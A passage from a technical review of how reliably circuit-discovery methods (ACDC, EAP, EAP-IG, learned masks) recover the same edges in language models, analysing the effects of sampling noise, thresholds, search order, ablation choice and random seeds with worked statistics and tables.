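Cancellation also happens within a single prompt. A component's output reaches the answer by many routes, and the gradient adds up their contributions. If one route contributes +1.00 and another −0.98, the total is 0.02, and an error of a few per cent on either route can more than double the total or reverse its sign. Kramár and colleagues describe false negatives caused by this cancellation as brittle. They drop parts of the gradient calculation at random so that the routes no longer cancel and the component's effect shows up in the score.

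### From noisy scores to changed edges

Suppose two edges have true means of 0.10 and 0.09, their scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of 0.10, and only one of them fits in the budget. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each average, its typical distance from the true mean, is 0.10/√100 = 0.01. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 0.01 × √2, or about 0.014. The true difference is 0.01, only 0.71 standard errors above zero. With roughly normal averages, the weaker edge comes out ahead in about 24% of samples. In general,

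P(flip) = Φ(−d√n / (σ√2))

where d is the gap between the true means, σ the standard deviation on single prompts, n the number of prompts, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution.

| Prompts | Standard error of each average | Order flips | Two independent runs keep different edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.020 | 36% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 24% | 36% |
| 400 | 0.005 | 8% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 1% | 3% |

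The example's standard deviation is about equal to the means, which is at the low end of what Méloux and colleagues often saw with EAP. If it were half as large, as it is with exact scores, the chance of a flip at 100 prompts would be 8% instead of 24%. Using four times as many prompts would reduce the chance by the same amount.

Assuming independent errors is a simplification, because a run scores both edges on the same prompts. If the two edges are links in one chain, a prompt that raises one score will probably raise the other, which makes their order more stable. At a correlation of 0.8, the chance of a flip with 100 prompts falls to about 6%. If the edges are alternative routes, so that one matters more when the other matters less, flips become more common, and the chance is 28% at a correlation of −0.5.

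Edges well above the cut-off are kept in almost every run. Suppose the cut-off is 0.095 and every edge's mean score has a standard error of 0.01. An edge with a true mean of 0.30 is kept in essentially every run, one at 0.125 in 99.9% of runs, one at 0.105 in 84%, one at 0.095 in half, and one at 0.085 in 16%.

How much the circuit changes between runs depends on how many edges score close to the cut-off. If 180 edges are always kept and 40 others each have an even chance of filling the last 20 places, two runs share 190 of their 200 edges on average, for a J of about 0.90. If only 100 edges are always kept and 200 others could fill the remaining 100 places, J falls to about 0.60. It is plausible that many edges score close to the cut-off in practice, because most scores are near zero. In Syed and colleagues' IOI scores, only six edges from outside the hand-found circuit scored beyond ±0.25.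 Keeping more edges usually lowers the cut-off to where scores are closer together.

An edge's average score can be reliable even when the standard deviation across single prompts is larger than the mean. Méloux and colleagues say that the low signal-to-noise ratio makes it precarious to identify stable circuits from a finite sample. But if the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 400 prompts reduces the standard error to 5% of the mean, which is enough to tell a strong edge from an irrelevant one, though not to rank edges whose mean scores differ by only 2%.

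Adding prompts shrinks the uncertain zone slowly. The chance that two edges with a fixed gap between their scores will swap order soon becomes negligible, but the width of the zone is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so four times as many prompts leave about half as many edges in doubt.

### What more prompts can't change

In the example, the standard error falls from 0.01 to 0.003 as the number of prompts rises from 100 to 1,000, but the standard deviation across single prompts stays at 0.10. The standard error measures uncertainty about the mean, while the standard deviation measures how much the edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. With exact scores, that variation comes from the model itself, so more data won't reduce it. A researcher could know the mean almost perfectly and still be unable to say how much the edge matters on the next prompt.

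Edge scores sometimes vary with the prompt's template. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* scored GPT-2 small's edges separately on each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts and extracted a circuit for each prompt. The circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The scores were gradient-based estimates, so approximation error may have contributed, but random noise would not produce groups that match the templates.

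An average over two such groups depends on the mixture. An edge that scores 0.4 on one group and 0 on the other has a mean of 0.2 if the groups are equally common and 0.1 if the first makes up a quarter of the prompts. No prompt has either of these scores, and a larger dataset with the same mixture only estimates the same average more precisely. The number of prompts can also overstate the evidence when many prompts share a template. If a researcher draws ten templates at random from a large pool in which half produce 0.4 and half produce 0, the standard error from the choice of templates is 0.2/√10, or about 0.06, whether each template supplies ten prompts or ten thousand.

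Adding more data does not remove approximation bias either. If the three prompts in the saturation example occurred in equal proportions, the mean score over a very large dataset would converge to 0.62 with exact patching and 0.20 with EAP.

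## How do thresholds, search order and example order change the edges kept?

Two runs on the same prompts can return different edges if their selection rules differ. EAP and EAP-IG score every edge once and apply a cut-off, so only the cut-off can vary at this stage. ACDC is more complicated because each deletion changes the conditions for testing the next edge.

### ACDC step by step

Conmy and colleagues begin with the full graph and remove edges in a single pass:

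1. Sort the nodes from the output back to the input (reverse topological order), so that ACDC reaches a node only after all the nodes that read from it.
2. At the current node, choose one incoming edge and tentatively replace its value with the corrupted one. Edges deleted earlier keep their corrupted values.
3. Run all the prompts in this state, and compute the average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the remaining circuit.
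4. Compare this figure with the divergence before the tentative removal. If it has risen by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Test the node's other incoming edges in the same way, then move to the next node.

If G is the full model, H the current circuit and e the edge under test, ACDC deletes e when

D(G ‖ H without e) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

where D is the average KL divergence. An edge whose removal brings the predictions closer to the full model's always goes, because the difference is then negative. Conmy and colleagues also tried a rule based on the absolute size of the change, which would keep such an edge if its effect was large, but it recovered the IOI circuit less well.

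The threshold limits how much each deletion can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. In a small model that completes Python documentation, a threshold of 0.005 left 258 of 1,377 edges. The 1,119 deletions together raised the divergence to 0.33, 66 times the threshold.

Some papers print the condition differently. An appendix by Conmy and colleagues generalises it to any metric F for which lower is better, but prints F(H) − F(H without e) < τ. As printed, this would delete an edge even if removing it did great damage, so the sign is almost certainly a mistake. Makou and colleagues print D(G ‖ H without e) < τ, which compares the total divergence, rather than the increase, with the threshold. Under that rule, the finished circuit's divergence would have to be below τ on the prompts used to find it. But the circuits they used to choose their thresholds had divergences of 0.24 to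 0.50 on validation prompts, at least 150 times the thresholds, so their software probably used the increase, as in the original algorithm. Implementing their rule as printed would usually give a much larger circuit at the same τ.

### When either of two edges is enough

Suppose edges A and B feed the same node, and either one alone is enough for the model to give its usual answer. If ACDC tests A first, the divergence doesn't rise because B is still in place, so ACDC deletes A. When it then tests B, the divergence jumps because both edges are now missing, so ACDC keeps B. If it tests B first, it deletes B and keeps A. The two circuits work equally well, but their Jaccard index on this part of the graph is 0.

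The disagreement can spread to earlier layers. If A is the only remaining edge out of a head, deleting A stops that head from affecting the output, so ACDC then deletes every edge into it as well. If ACDC deletes B instead, it keeps that head and whichever of its inputs matter. An arbitrary choice near the output can therefore determine which of two branches survives.

Conmy and colleagues demonstrated the basic effect in a toy transformer with one layer and two heads. Its MLP computes

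1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where x and y are the heads' outputs and ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1, so the network acts as an OR gate. On a prompt where both heads output 1, ACDC deleted the first input it tested and kept the other.

A gradient score can miss both edges. When x and y are both 1, the value inside the ReLU is −1, where the function is flat. Slightly lowering x or y has no effect, so EAP gives both edges a score of zero. Conmy and colleagues tested a gradient-based ranking of heads on this model, and it found neither input.

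More accurate scores would not solve the problem. Exact patching of x alone gives 1 − ReLU(1 − 0 − 1) = 1, the same output as before, so the exact score is also zero. A method that ranks edges by their individual effects would put both at the bottom, although removing both changes the output from 1 to 0. ACDC tests the second edge after deleting the first, so it keeps one of them, but which one depends on the order of testing.

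EAP-IG may do better here because it blends the whole prompt towards its corrupted version, which lowers x and y together. If both fall in equal steps from 1 to 0, the gradient is 0 while they are above 0.5 and 1 once below it. With five steps, as in Hanna and colleagues' version, each edge gets a score of 0.4, and both could enter the circuit. This calculation assumes that the heads' outputs change in proportion to the blend, which real heads need not do.

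### Experiments with the search order

Searching from output to input doesn't determine the order in which ACDC visits heads in the same layer. These heads run in parallel, and their numbers are arbitrary labels. The 12 heads in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers can be renumbered in about 10¹⁰⁴ ways without changing the model's behaviour, and each numbering gives ACDC a different search order.

Conmy and colleagues normally went through the heads in a layer from the highest-numbered to the lowest. They reversed this order for the induction task, in which a model continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Using a model with two layers and 305 edges, they found that the reversed order was important for getting better results, meaning a lower divergence for a given number of edges. Order can therefore affect the quality of a circuit as well as its contents.

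They also describe inconsistency between runs when ACDC tries to match the full model's logit difference instead of minimising KL divergence. Under this objective, ACDC deletes an edge if doing so increases the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's by less than τ. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.11, the figure they give for IOI, and removing a certain edge always lowers the circuit's value by 0.3. ACDC removes the edge if the circuit is at 5.0, because that brings it closer to the model, but at 3.5 removal takes it further away, so ACDC keeps the edge unless τ is above 0.3. In a modified early version of ACDC that maximised the logit difference, the circuit's value ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run.

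Conmy and colleagues say that this overshooting makes runs inconsistent and increases the dependence on order, but they don't report how much the runs overlap. KL divergence avoids this problem because it is zero for the full model and can't be negative, so a circuit can't overshoot. Order can still matter, as in the OR gate example.

The clearest evidence comes from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which ran ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 small with the threshold fixed at 0.00398. The search always went through the layers from last to first, and only the order of the heads within each layer changed. The paper ran this experiment once with corrupted values in place of the removed edges and once with zeros.

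| Replacement | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one circuit | Average circuit size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted values | 174 | 608 | 353 | 90.75% |
| Zeros | 302 | 6,951 | 2,195 | 87.50% |

Order changes a substantial part of the circuit, but not all of it. With corrupted values, the edges kept under every order make up about half of an average circuit, and the other 434 edges in the union appear in 41% of the circuits on average. With zeros, the edges kept under every order make up only 14% of an average circuit, and the other edges in the union appear in 28% of the circuits on average.

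Dividing the second column by the third gives 0.29 for corrupted values and 0.04 for zeros. Each ratio covers all the runs at once, so it is a minimum for the J between any two of them. Any two circuits found with corrupted values therefore have a J of at least 0.29. Some of the difference may also come from circuit size, since a fixed threshold doesn't guarantee that every order leaves the same number of edges.

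Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name. The full model scores 100%, because Chen and colleagues kept only the prompts it answered correctly. They say reordering the heads does little harm to circuit quality, and the average accuracies are consistent with this. However, the averages don't show how much accuracy varied between orders, or whether the circuits failed on the same prompts.

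Chen and colleagues present the result as evidence against a unique mechanism for each task, and a later section examines that wider argument. Head numbers have no meaning in the model, so any difference in ACDC's edge list that comes from them is a product of the search. The overlap figures don't show how much of the difference comes from true substitutes like A and B, and how much from weak edges whose effects are close to the threshold.

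### Thresholds and edge budgets

When EAP or EAP-IG keeps the top k edges from a fixed set of scores, the circuit at a smaller budget is contained in the circuit at a larger one. For example, the top 200 edges are all among the top 400, so J is 0.5 purely because the circuits differ in size. Applying two thresholds to one list of scores also produces nested circuits. Removing edges that no longer lie on a path from input to output preserves the nesting, because any path in the smaller circuit also exists in the larger one. Low overlap between budgets is therefore not evidence that the method has changed its ranking of the edges.

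ACDC's circuits need not be nested. In a variation on the earlier example, A and B are close but imperfect substitutes. Removing A alone raises the divergence by 0.04, removing B alone by 0.02, and removing both by 0.50.

| Threshold τ | Kept if A comes first | Kept if B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | A and B | A and B |
| 0.03 | A | A |
| 0.05 | B | A |

When ACDC tests edge A before edge B, raising the threshold from 0.03 to 0.05 replaces A with B in the circuit. At 0.03, ACDC keeps A because removing it changes the metric by 0.04, and then removes B. At 0.05, it removes A and then has to keep B. The two circuits are the same size but share no edges. The search order changes the result only at 0.05, so a test of order dependence at a single threshold could miss it.

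In real models, the threshold most visibly affects circuit size. Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.000001, each about 2.5 times the next. Moving one step up or down from their chosen threshold changed circuit size by a factor of about two to three, so size was very roughly inversely proportional to the threshold in this range. Even if ACDC's circuits were perfectly nested, neighbouring thresholds would give a J of only 0.33 to 0.5, far below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues suggest for a stable circuit.

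For each model, they chose a threshold for which no alternative gave both a smaller circuit and a lower divergence. This was reasonable, but several thresholds usually meet that criterion, so other choices were possible. The chosen values ranged from about 0.00025 to 0.0016. The complete extraction took about 736 GPU-hours, which they say limited how many thresholds and repeated draws they could explore.

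A result about what the edges do can be much more stable across thresholds than the list of edges. Makou and colleagues compared how much edges found only with words of a certain frequency helped the circuit on words of that frequency and on words of other frequencies. Moving to a neighbouring threshold changed the ratio between the two by at most 5.5 percentage points.

The same threshold can produce circuits of different sizes when the prompts change. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model in the study, it kept an average of 3.2% of the edges for the rarest words in the main comparison and 2.5% for the most common ones. At those average sizes, J can't exceed 0.78, even if the larger circuit contains every edge in the smaller one. The average J between word-frequency bands in that model was only 0.37, so differences in size account for a small part of the disagreement.

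The threshold can also determine which kinds of component appear. In the Python documentation task, raising it from 0.005 to 0.095 cut the circuit from 258 edges to 34. Only the larger circuit includes a supporting head that earlier researchers had found by hand. The smaller circuit also reproduces the model's behaviour much less accurately. The full model's logit difference averages 0.48 in favour of the right answer, but the smaller circuit's averages −1.7, so it tends to score a wrong answer higher.

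Something similar happens on IOI with "negative" heads, which lower the logit of the correct name. Using KL divergence, Conmy and colleagues recovered these heads only at very low thresholds, along with many heads that were not in the circuit found by hand. Someone who ran ACDC only at a higher threshold could easily conclude that the model has no negative heads.

### The order of the examples

Shuffling a fixed set of prompt pairs doesn't change the average scores in EAP and EAP-IG, or the average divergence in ACDC, because a mean doesn't depend on order. Shuffling can change the circuit only if it changes something else in the process.

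Example order may change which examples the method uses. If a script takes the first 100 lines of a file, shuffling the file produces a new sample, with its own sampling error. The effect of resampling is well documented, but it comes from the choice of prompts, not their order. Makou and colleagues blur this distinction. They compare the differences between their word-frequency bands with the variation from running ACDC "twice on the same data", but each repeated draw used newly sampled words and new sequences.

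Shuffling may also change how clean and corrupted prompts are paired. In two tests on small transformers built to carry out known algorithms, Conmy and colleagues made the corrupted set by randomly rearranging the clean prompts so that none was paired with itself. Another random arrangement would give most prompts a different partner and could change the edge scores. On other tasks, a bug that shuffles the clean list but not the corrupted one could have the same effect. The effect on the edges is an inference from the fact that scores depend on the pair.

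Order could matter directly in mask training, with its updates after each batch, but random numbers also affect the result. In Bhaskar and colleagues' method, each edge has a learned value α and receives a random draw u between 0 and 1 during training. Leaving out a final stretching and clipping step, the mask is

σ((1/β) log(u / (1 − u)) + log α)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how strongly the noise affects the result. Two seeds give different draws, so training may settle on different edges. Chen and colleagues list this noise and the random starting values as sources of variation.

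On IOI, Bhaskar and colleagues' method with its original KL objective produced circuits averaging about 499 edges. Across seeds, 226 edges appeared in every circuit and 787 in at least one, and the lowest J between two circuits was 0.34. With DiscoGP, a related method from Yu and colleagues, two runs that differed only in their seeds had a J of 0.185, although both circuits answered every IOI prompt correctly. These results show that the seed has a large effect. They don't show the effect of example order alone, because the comparisons don't vary the order while holding the noise and starting values fixed.

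### Names and batches

Chen and colleagues also tested EAP, which has no random step. They changed only the names in the IOI prompts, for instance from John and Mary to Alice and Bob. The average J between the resulting circuits fell as the edge budget rose. Chance can't explain the fall, because chance overlap rises with the budget. A likelier explanation is that a larger budget lowers the cut-off to where scores are more crowded.

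They conclude that EAP is sensitive to information irrelevant to the task. The result shows that its edge list depends on the names, which are irrelevant to the task as a person defines it but may still affect the model. A head may attend more strongly to some names than to others, so the same heads could perform the same function for both sets of names while the ranking of their edges changed near the cut-off. Exact scores could vary in this way too, so the experiment doesn't show that EAP's gradient approximation causes the difference.

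If each run draws a small sample of names from the same pool, some disagreement between runs is ordinary sampling error and should shrink as each run includes more names. A difference that remained with large samples would suggest a systematic effect of the names. Chen and colleagues also report that EAP's circuits performed much worse on IOI than ACDC's with the same number of edges, so part of the disagreement is between circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour well.

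According to an appendix to the paper, EAP is also sensitive to batching, which is how a program groups prompts for processing. The experiment there varies the names, not the batches, so it doesn't support this claim. If the program takes a single average of all the prompts' scores, batching should change the result only by tiny rounding differences.

Example order could still matter because of details in the code. Suppose a program splits 100 prompts into batches of 32, 32, 32 and 4, averages the scores within each batch and then averages the four results. Each prompt in the last batch counts eight times as much as any other, and shuffling the prompts changes which four get the extra weight.

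Taking absolute values after averaging each batch would also make an edge's score depend on how the prompts are grouped. Suppose an edge scores +0.5 on two prompts and −0.5 on two others, and the batch size is two. Its final score is 0.5 if each batch contains scores of the same sign, but 0 if each batch contains one of each. The edge could then rank near the top or at the bottom on the same prompts. Both cases are hypothetical, not documented faults in published EAP experiments. A researcher can check for such effects by shuffling the pairs and changing the batch size to see whether the scores change.

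## How much depends on the scoring method and the ablation?

After fixing the prompts, threshold and search order, a researcher still has to choose how to estimate the edge scores, how to combine them across prompts, and what value to substitute for a removed edge. Méloux and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by varying them on a fixed dataset.

### Seven settings on one model

The study's main example uses Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a version of Llama-3.2-1B that Meta trained further to follow instructions. The study compared four estimators. The first is plain EAP. The second is the usual form of EAP-IG, which blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts ("inputs" below). The third, "activations", is a version of EAP-IG that blends the internal values directly. The fourth, "clean-corrupted", uses only the two ends of the path between clean and corrupted. The study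 combined scores with either a sum, which ranks edges the same way as a mean, or a median. To ablate an edge, it replaced the edge's value with the corrupted value, the average over the dataset, or the average at each token position.

Each cell below gives the number of edges, the circuit error and the Jaccard index with the median circuit for that task.

| Estimator, combination, replacement | Greater-than | IOI | SVA |
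|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, corrupted | 23 / 0.20 / 0.417 | 3 / 0.69 / 0.286 | 18 / 0.76 / 0.536 |
| EAP-IG activations, sum, corrupted | 17 / 0.20 / 0.098 | 12 / 0.69 / 0.125 | 24 / 0.76 / 0.531 |
| EAP-IG inputs, median, corrupted | 10 / 0.20 / 0.086 | 6 / 0.69 / 1.000 | 21 / 0.75 / 0.840 |
| EAP-IG inputs, sum, average | 28 / 0.19 / 1.000 | 7 / 0.72 / 0.182 | 24 / 0.73 / 0.960 |
| EAP-IG inputs, sum, average by position | 33 / 0.41 / 0.298 | 6 / 0.82 / 1.000 | 22 / 0.73 / 0.808 |
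| EAP-IG inputs, sum, corrupted | 16 / 0.20 / 0.571 | 7 / 0.69 / 0.182 | 25 / 0.75 / 1.000 |
| Clean-corrupted, sum, corrupted | 16 / 0.20 / 0.419 | 9 / 0.69 / 0.071 | 16 / 0.76 / 0.577 |

The lowest overlaps are 0.086 on greater-than and 0.071 on IOI. Given the circuit sizes, the greater-than circuits, with 10 and 28 edges, share three edges, and the IOI circuits, with 9 and 6, share one. Overlap can be moderate even when one circuit contains the other. The greater-than circuit with a J of 0.571 has 16 edges, all of which are in the 28-edge median circuit. Replacing corrupted values with averages therefore added 12 edges and removed none.

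The 0.086 can't be blamed on any single setting, because those two circuits differ in both the combination and the replacement. In four other cases the usual configuration (EAP-IG inputs, sum, corrupted) is itself the median circuit, so every other row differs from it in one respect only. This gives a cleaner comparison:

| Model and task | J after changing the estimator | J after replacing sum with median | J after replacing corrupted values with averages |
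|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, SVA | 0.53 to 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SVA | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.02 to 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.04 to 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.78 to 1.00 |

In these cases, changing the estimator usually altered the circuit more than changing the replacement did, possibly because the replacement value in EAP's formula affects only the difference z′ − z, not the gradient. Circuit size also matters, as the lowest values for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI come from comparing a 7-edge circuit with circuits of 117 and 448 edges.

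ACDC may be more sensitive to the replacement, because every edge it deletes keeps the replacement value during all later tests. In the search-order experiment by Chen and colleagues, ACDC's IOI circuits were about six times as large with zeros as with corrupted values.

### What can such small circuits show?

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has about 387,000 edges, counted by the convention that gives GPT-2 small 32,491. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges, which would be at least about 3,900 in the Llama model. The circuits in the first table have between 3 and 33 edges.

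The selection rule explains much of this. Méloux and colleagues start with the 30 highest-scoring edges and add more, up to 2,000, until a path connects the input to the output, whether or not the resulting circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

On IOI, the circuits' predictions differ from the full model's on 69 to 82% of prompts. The five configurations that use corrupted values all have an error of 0.69, although their circuits range from 3 to 12 edges and several overlap very little. The same five all have an error of 0.20 on greater-than and 0.75 or 0.76 on SVA. If these edges had a large effect, the error should depend on which of them the circuit contains. Probably so little information gets through any of these circuits that the model behaves almost as it would on the corrupted prompt. An edge common to all of them could in principle have the same effect on each, but with an error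 of 0.69, that effect would be small.

The base Llama model shows a similar pattern. On IOI, circuits of 7 and 117 edges both have an error of 0.64, and a circuit of 448 edges still has an error of 0.59. The error of an empty circuit would be a useful baseline for judging how much the selected edges contribute.

The paper's KL divergences, about 0.000009 for most of the IOI circuits, seem too small to fit these high errors. A true average divergence that small would limit the average shift in probability to about 0.2 percentage points, too little to change most answers. The software probably averaged over the vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens instead of summing over it. Summing would give a divergence of about 1.2, which fits the poor accuracy much better.

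The experiment is therefore weak evidence that several different circuits can explain the same behaviour, because most of the Llama circuits don't explain it. It is better evidence that the estimators disagree about which edges matter most. That is still a problem, since the top 30 edges ought to be the easiest to agree on. However, pruning can exaggerate the disagreement, because when one edge in a chain drops out of the top 30, pruning also removes the edges that depend on it.

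GPT-2 small's circuits are more accurate, with IOI errors between 0.10 and 0.14, but even here, circuits with similar errors can contain mostly different edges. A 5-edge circuit with an error of 0.10 and a 20-edge circuit with an error of 0.11 share only one edge.

### A small core and a large periphery

These settings varied together across the 330 greater-than circuits from GPT-2 small described earlier. The circuits contain 464 edges between them, but only four or seven of those (published counts differ) appear in more than 80% of circuits.

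Half of those 464 edges, 233, appear in fewer than 10% of the circuits, so a single run gives little reason to trust any one of them. A handful appear in more than 80%. If each run picked its edges at random, even an inclusion frequency of 10% would be far above what chance could produce, so chance doesn't explain why this handful recurs.

The core is only a small part of a typical circuit, though. The average circuit size equals the sum of all the edges' inclusion frequencies, which is between about 45 and 140 edges based on the published counts. Even a seven-edge core makes up at most about 14% of an average circuit. Most of the rest comes from edges with intermediate frequencies, such as the 87 to 90 edges that appear in 30 to 80% of circuits. Some of these may be reliable under particular settings, so they aren't necessarily noise.

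An edge can also recur across settings without being specific to the task. The most frequent one, from the second-to-last MLP block to the output, may matter for many kinds of prediction. All four estimators rely on gradients, so they could share a bias towards the same edges. Exact patching of the few recurrent edges would check this with fairly little compute.

Méloux and colleagues also plotted the 330 circuits on a two-dimensional map that places similar circuits close together. None of the estimators produced a consistently tighter cluster than the others, so choosing a better estimator from this family would not be enough to stabilize the results when the other settings vary.

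### Noise in place of a corrupted prompt

In another experiment on GPT-2 small, the same researchers replaced the corrupted prompt with noise added to the relevant token embeddings. They kept the noise's direction fixed and ran discovery on the IOI and greater-than tasks at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5.

As the amplitude increased, circuit error generally rose and the pairwise J fell. Above 0.5, the circuits became more stable again but performed poorly. The coefficients of variation of both measures peaked at an amplitude of around 0.2, where the average error was still fairly low. Méloux and colleagues suggest this amplitude as a starting point for stress tests of GPT-2 small.

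The peak doesn't necessarily mean that the spread grew, since a falling average J raises the coefficient of variation even if the spread stays constant. The renewed stability at high amplitudes isn't reassuring either, because noise that destroys most of the input could lead every run to the same few edges even if they have little to do with the task.

Noise also changes what an edge score measures. In the usual IOI pair, the next word should be a name in both prompts, and only the evidence about which name differs. An edge that carries the signal that a name comes next has the same value in both prompts, so it scores close to zero. Noise may disrupt that value and give the edge a high score. Both scores can be correct, because the first measures the edge's role in choosing between names and the second its role in producing the answer at all.

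The noise amplitude also affects what the ablation measures. Very weak noise tests sensitivity to slight disturbances, whereas strong noise comes closer to removing the input. A circuit may therefore change between amplitudes of 0.05 and 1 because the two runs measure different things. Disagreement between runs that use fresh noise of the same amplitude is better evidence of instability, because those runs measure nearly the same thing.

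### The same edges under different ablations

In the first table, two configurations found the same six edges on IOI, since both have six edges and a J of 1 with the median circuit. The error is 0.69 for the configuration that used corrupted values outside the circuit and 0.82 for the one that used averages by position. Because the circuits are the same, the ablation used for testing must account for the difference.

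Researchers knew about this problem before the recent work on stability. Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders, *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust*, for the finding that faithfulness scores can depend on how the experimenter performs the ablation, and for evidence that a good average score can hide large differences between prompts.

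In their own results, the choice of ablation had a large effect on circuits that work well. Under corrupted values, ACDC's circuits for the word-copying task had average accuracies between 0.42 and 0.96, depending on the Pythia model. Under per-position mean ablation, the range was 0.14 to 0.68. Under zero ablation, the accuracy of circuits in the three largest models fell to near chance.

The choice of ablation also affects how useful individual edges appear. The researchers took the edges that ACDC found for only one band of word frequencies and added them to the universal core. In Pythia-410M, this raised accuracy by 0.450 with corrupted values, 0.361 with averages and 0.001 with zeros. In Pythia-70M, adding such edges raised accuracy by 0.122 with corrupted values but lowered it by 0.115 with zeros. A researcher who tested only with zeros might dismiss edges that seem important under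 the other two ablations.

These circuits came from a search that used corrupted values, so testing them with zeros is a demanding check. Corrupted values preserve the information that the clean and corrupted prompts share, so the search can drop edges that carry only that information. Zeros remove the shared information too. Failure under zeros shows that a circuit isn't sufficient on its own, but not that the search made a mistake, because sufficiency is a stronger requirement than explaining the difference between two prompts.

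Changing the ablation changes both the method and the circuit it is meant to find, so two circuits found with different ablations can disagree even with perfect scoring and unlimited prompts. To estimate how much of the disagreement is error, a researcher could repeat each run on fresh prompts and compare the variation within each ablation with the difference between ablations.

### ACDC against EAP-IG

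Makou and colleagues also compared ACDC and EAP-IG on the same task with the same number of edges. For each ACDC circuit, they ranked the edges by EAP-IG score and kept as many as ACDC had kept. The last column shows how closely ACDC's circuits matched each other when the words and sequences were redrawn from the same frequency band.

| Model | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy | J, ACDC and EAP-IG | Edges in common | J, repeated ACDC draws |
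|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.80 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 59% | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 48% | 0.45 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 53% | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 44% | 0.39 |

The cross-method J runs from 0.28 to 0.60. The high value for the smallest model partly reflects its higher chance level, about 0.18.

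Switching from ACDC to EAP-IG gives a J only 0.1 to 0.2 lower than repeating ACDC on a fresh sample. A J of 0.32 between methods looks less dramatic when ACDC reaches only 0.45 with itself. The two comparisons aren't quite equivalent, since a fresh sample changes the prompts and switching methods does not.

The accuracies are a bigger obstacle because, in the four larger models, the comparison is between a circuit that performs the task and one that mostly doesn't. In Pythia-410M, EAP-IG kept nearly half of ACDC's edges but reached an accuracy of 0.09, compared with 0.96 for ACDC. Makou and colleagues explain that ranking edges individually doesn't guarantee a coherent circuit. A few missing edges can block a route even when the method has found most of the others.

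EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to reach half of the full model's accuracy. Working circuits from the two methods would therefore differ in size, so directed containment is a better way to compare them than J.

These results don't establish that ACDC is generally the better method. Makou and colleagues themselves note that EAP-IG has the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and Hanna and colleagues found faithful EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small. The copying task in Pythia may be unusually ill-suited to edge-by-edge ranking. Plain EAP's overlap with ACDC (J between 0.25 and 0.59) was about the same as EAP-IG's, so the extra gradient steps in EAP-IG brought its edge list only slightly closer to ACDC's.

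### Random seeds

Changing only the seed keeps the prompts and the ablation fixed, so it tests the method more directly. The clearest figures for learned masks are the IOI results from Chen and colleagues described earlier. With Bhaskar and colleagues' method, edges that were selected with some seeds but not others appeared in about half of the circuits on average, so whether many of these edges were selected depended heavily on the seed.

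DiscoGP was even less consistent. Its two runs shared only about 31% of their edges, assuming the circuits were similar in size. Both circuits answered every prompt correctly, so poor accuracy can't explain the disagreement, though it might for the small Llama circuits. Both results are for IOI, and mask training may have fewer equally good choices on other tasks.

ACDC has no random step of this kind, but Makou and colleagues found that rerunning it with identical seeds on their system could still return slightly different circuits. They don't identify the cause. Rounding differences are plausible, because they could change ACDC's decision about a single borderline edge, which can affect every later test.

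In their preliminary work, a lower-precision number format produced discrepancies on Pythia, so they ran everything in 32-bit precision. The original ACDC code failed on these models, so they switched to another implementation, AutoCircuit. Reproducing a circuit edge for edge would require knowing the precision and software version as well as the seed.

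## Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Suppose two runs on the same model, each using a different set of prompts, return circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.4, and both circuits reproduce the model's behaviour well. There are three main explanations. Noisy scores may have made the runs include different marginal edges. The model may be redundant, so that several subgraphs can each produce the behaviour. Or the model may compute its answers differently on the two sets of prompts. More than one of these can be true, but they have different consequences for the claim that a circuit implements a task.

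| | Estimation noise | Redundancy | Real variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of more prompts | Repeated runs converge | One method may settle on a single circuit, but other seeds or search orders keep finding others | Circuits for each kind of prompt become more consistent, but stay different from one another |
| Most useful test | Repeat the run on larger samples from the same source | Test both circuits on the same prompts, then ablate the alternatives separately and together | Test each circuit on the other's kind of prompt |
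| Effect on "this circuit implements the task" | Holds for the stable edges, while the others need an estimate of uncertainty | The circuit may be sufficient, but the model need not depend on it | Holds only for the kind of prompt tested |

Testing each circuit on the other's prompts can reveal real variation, but it can't distinguish noise from redundancy, because the circuits should pass in both cases. Joint ablation is better at separating noise from redundancy. Removing two weak, unrelated edges together should do about as much damage as the two separate removals added together, while removing two substitutes, like edges A and B in the ACDC example, does far more.

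### Instability and non-identifiability

When several circuits meet the criteria equally well (non-identifiability), a slight change in the sample can change which one is selected, making runs unstable. But noise can make runs unstable even if there is a single best circuit, so instability doesn't prove non-identifiability.

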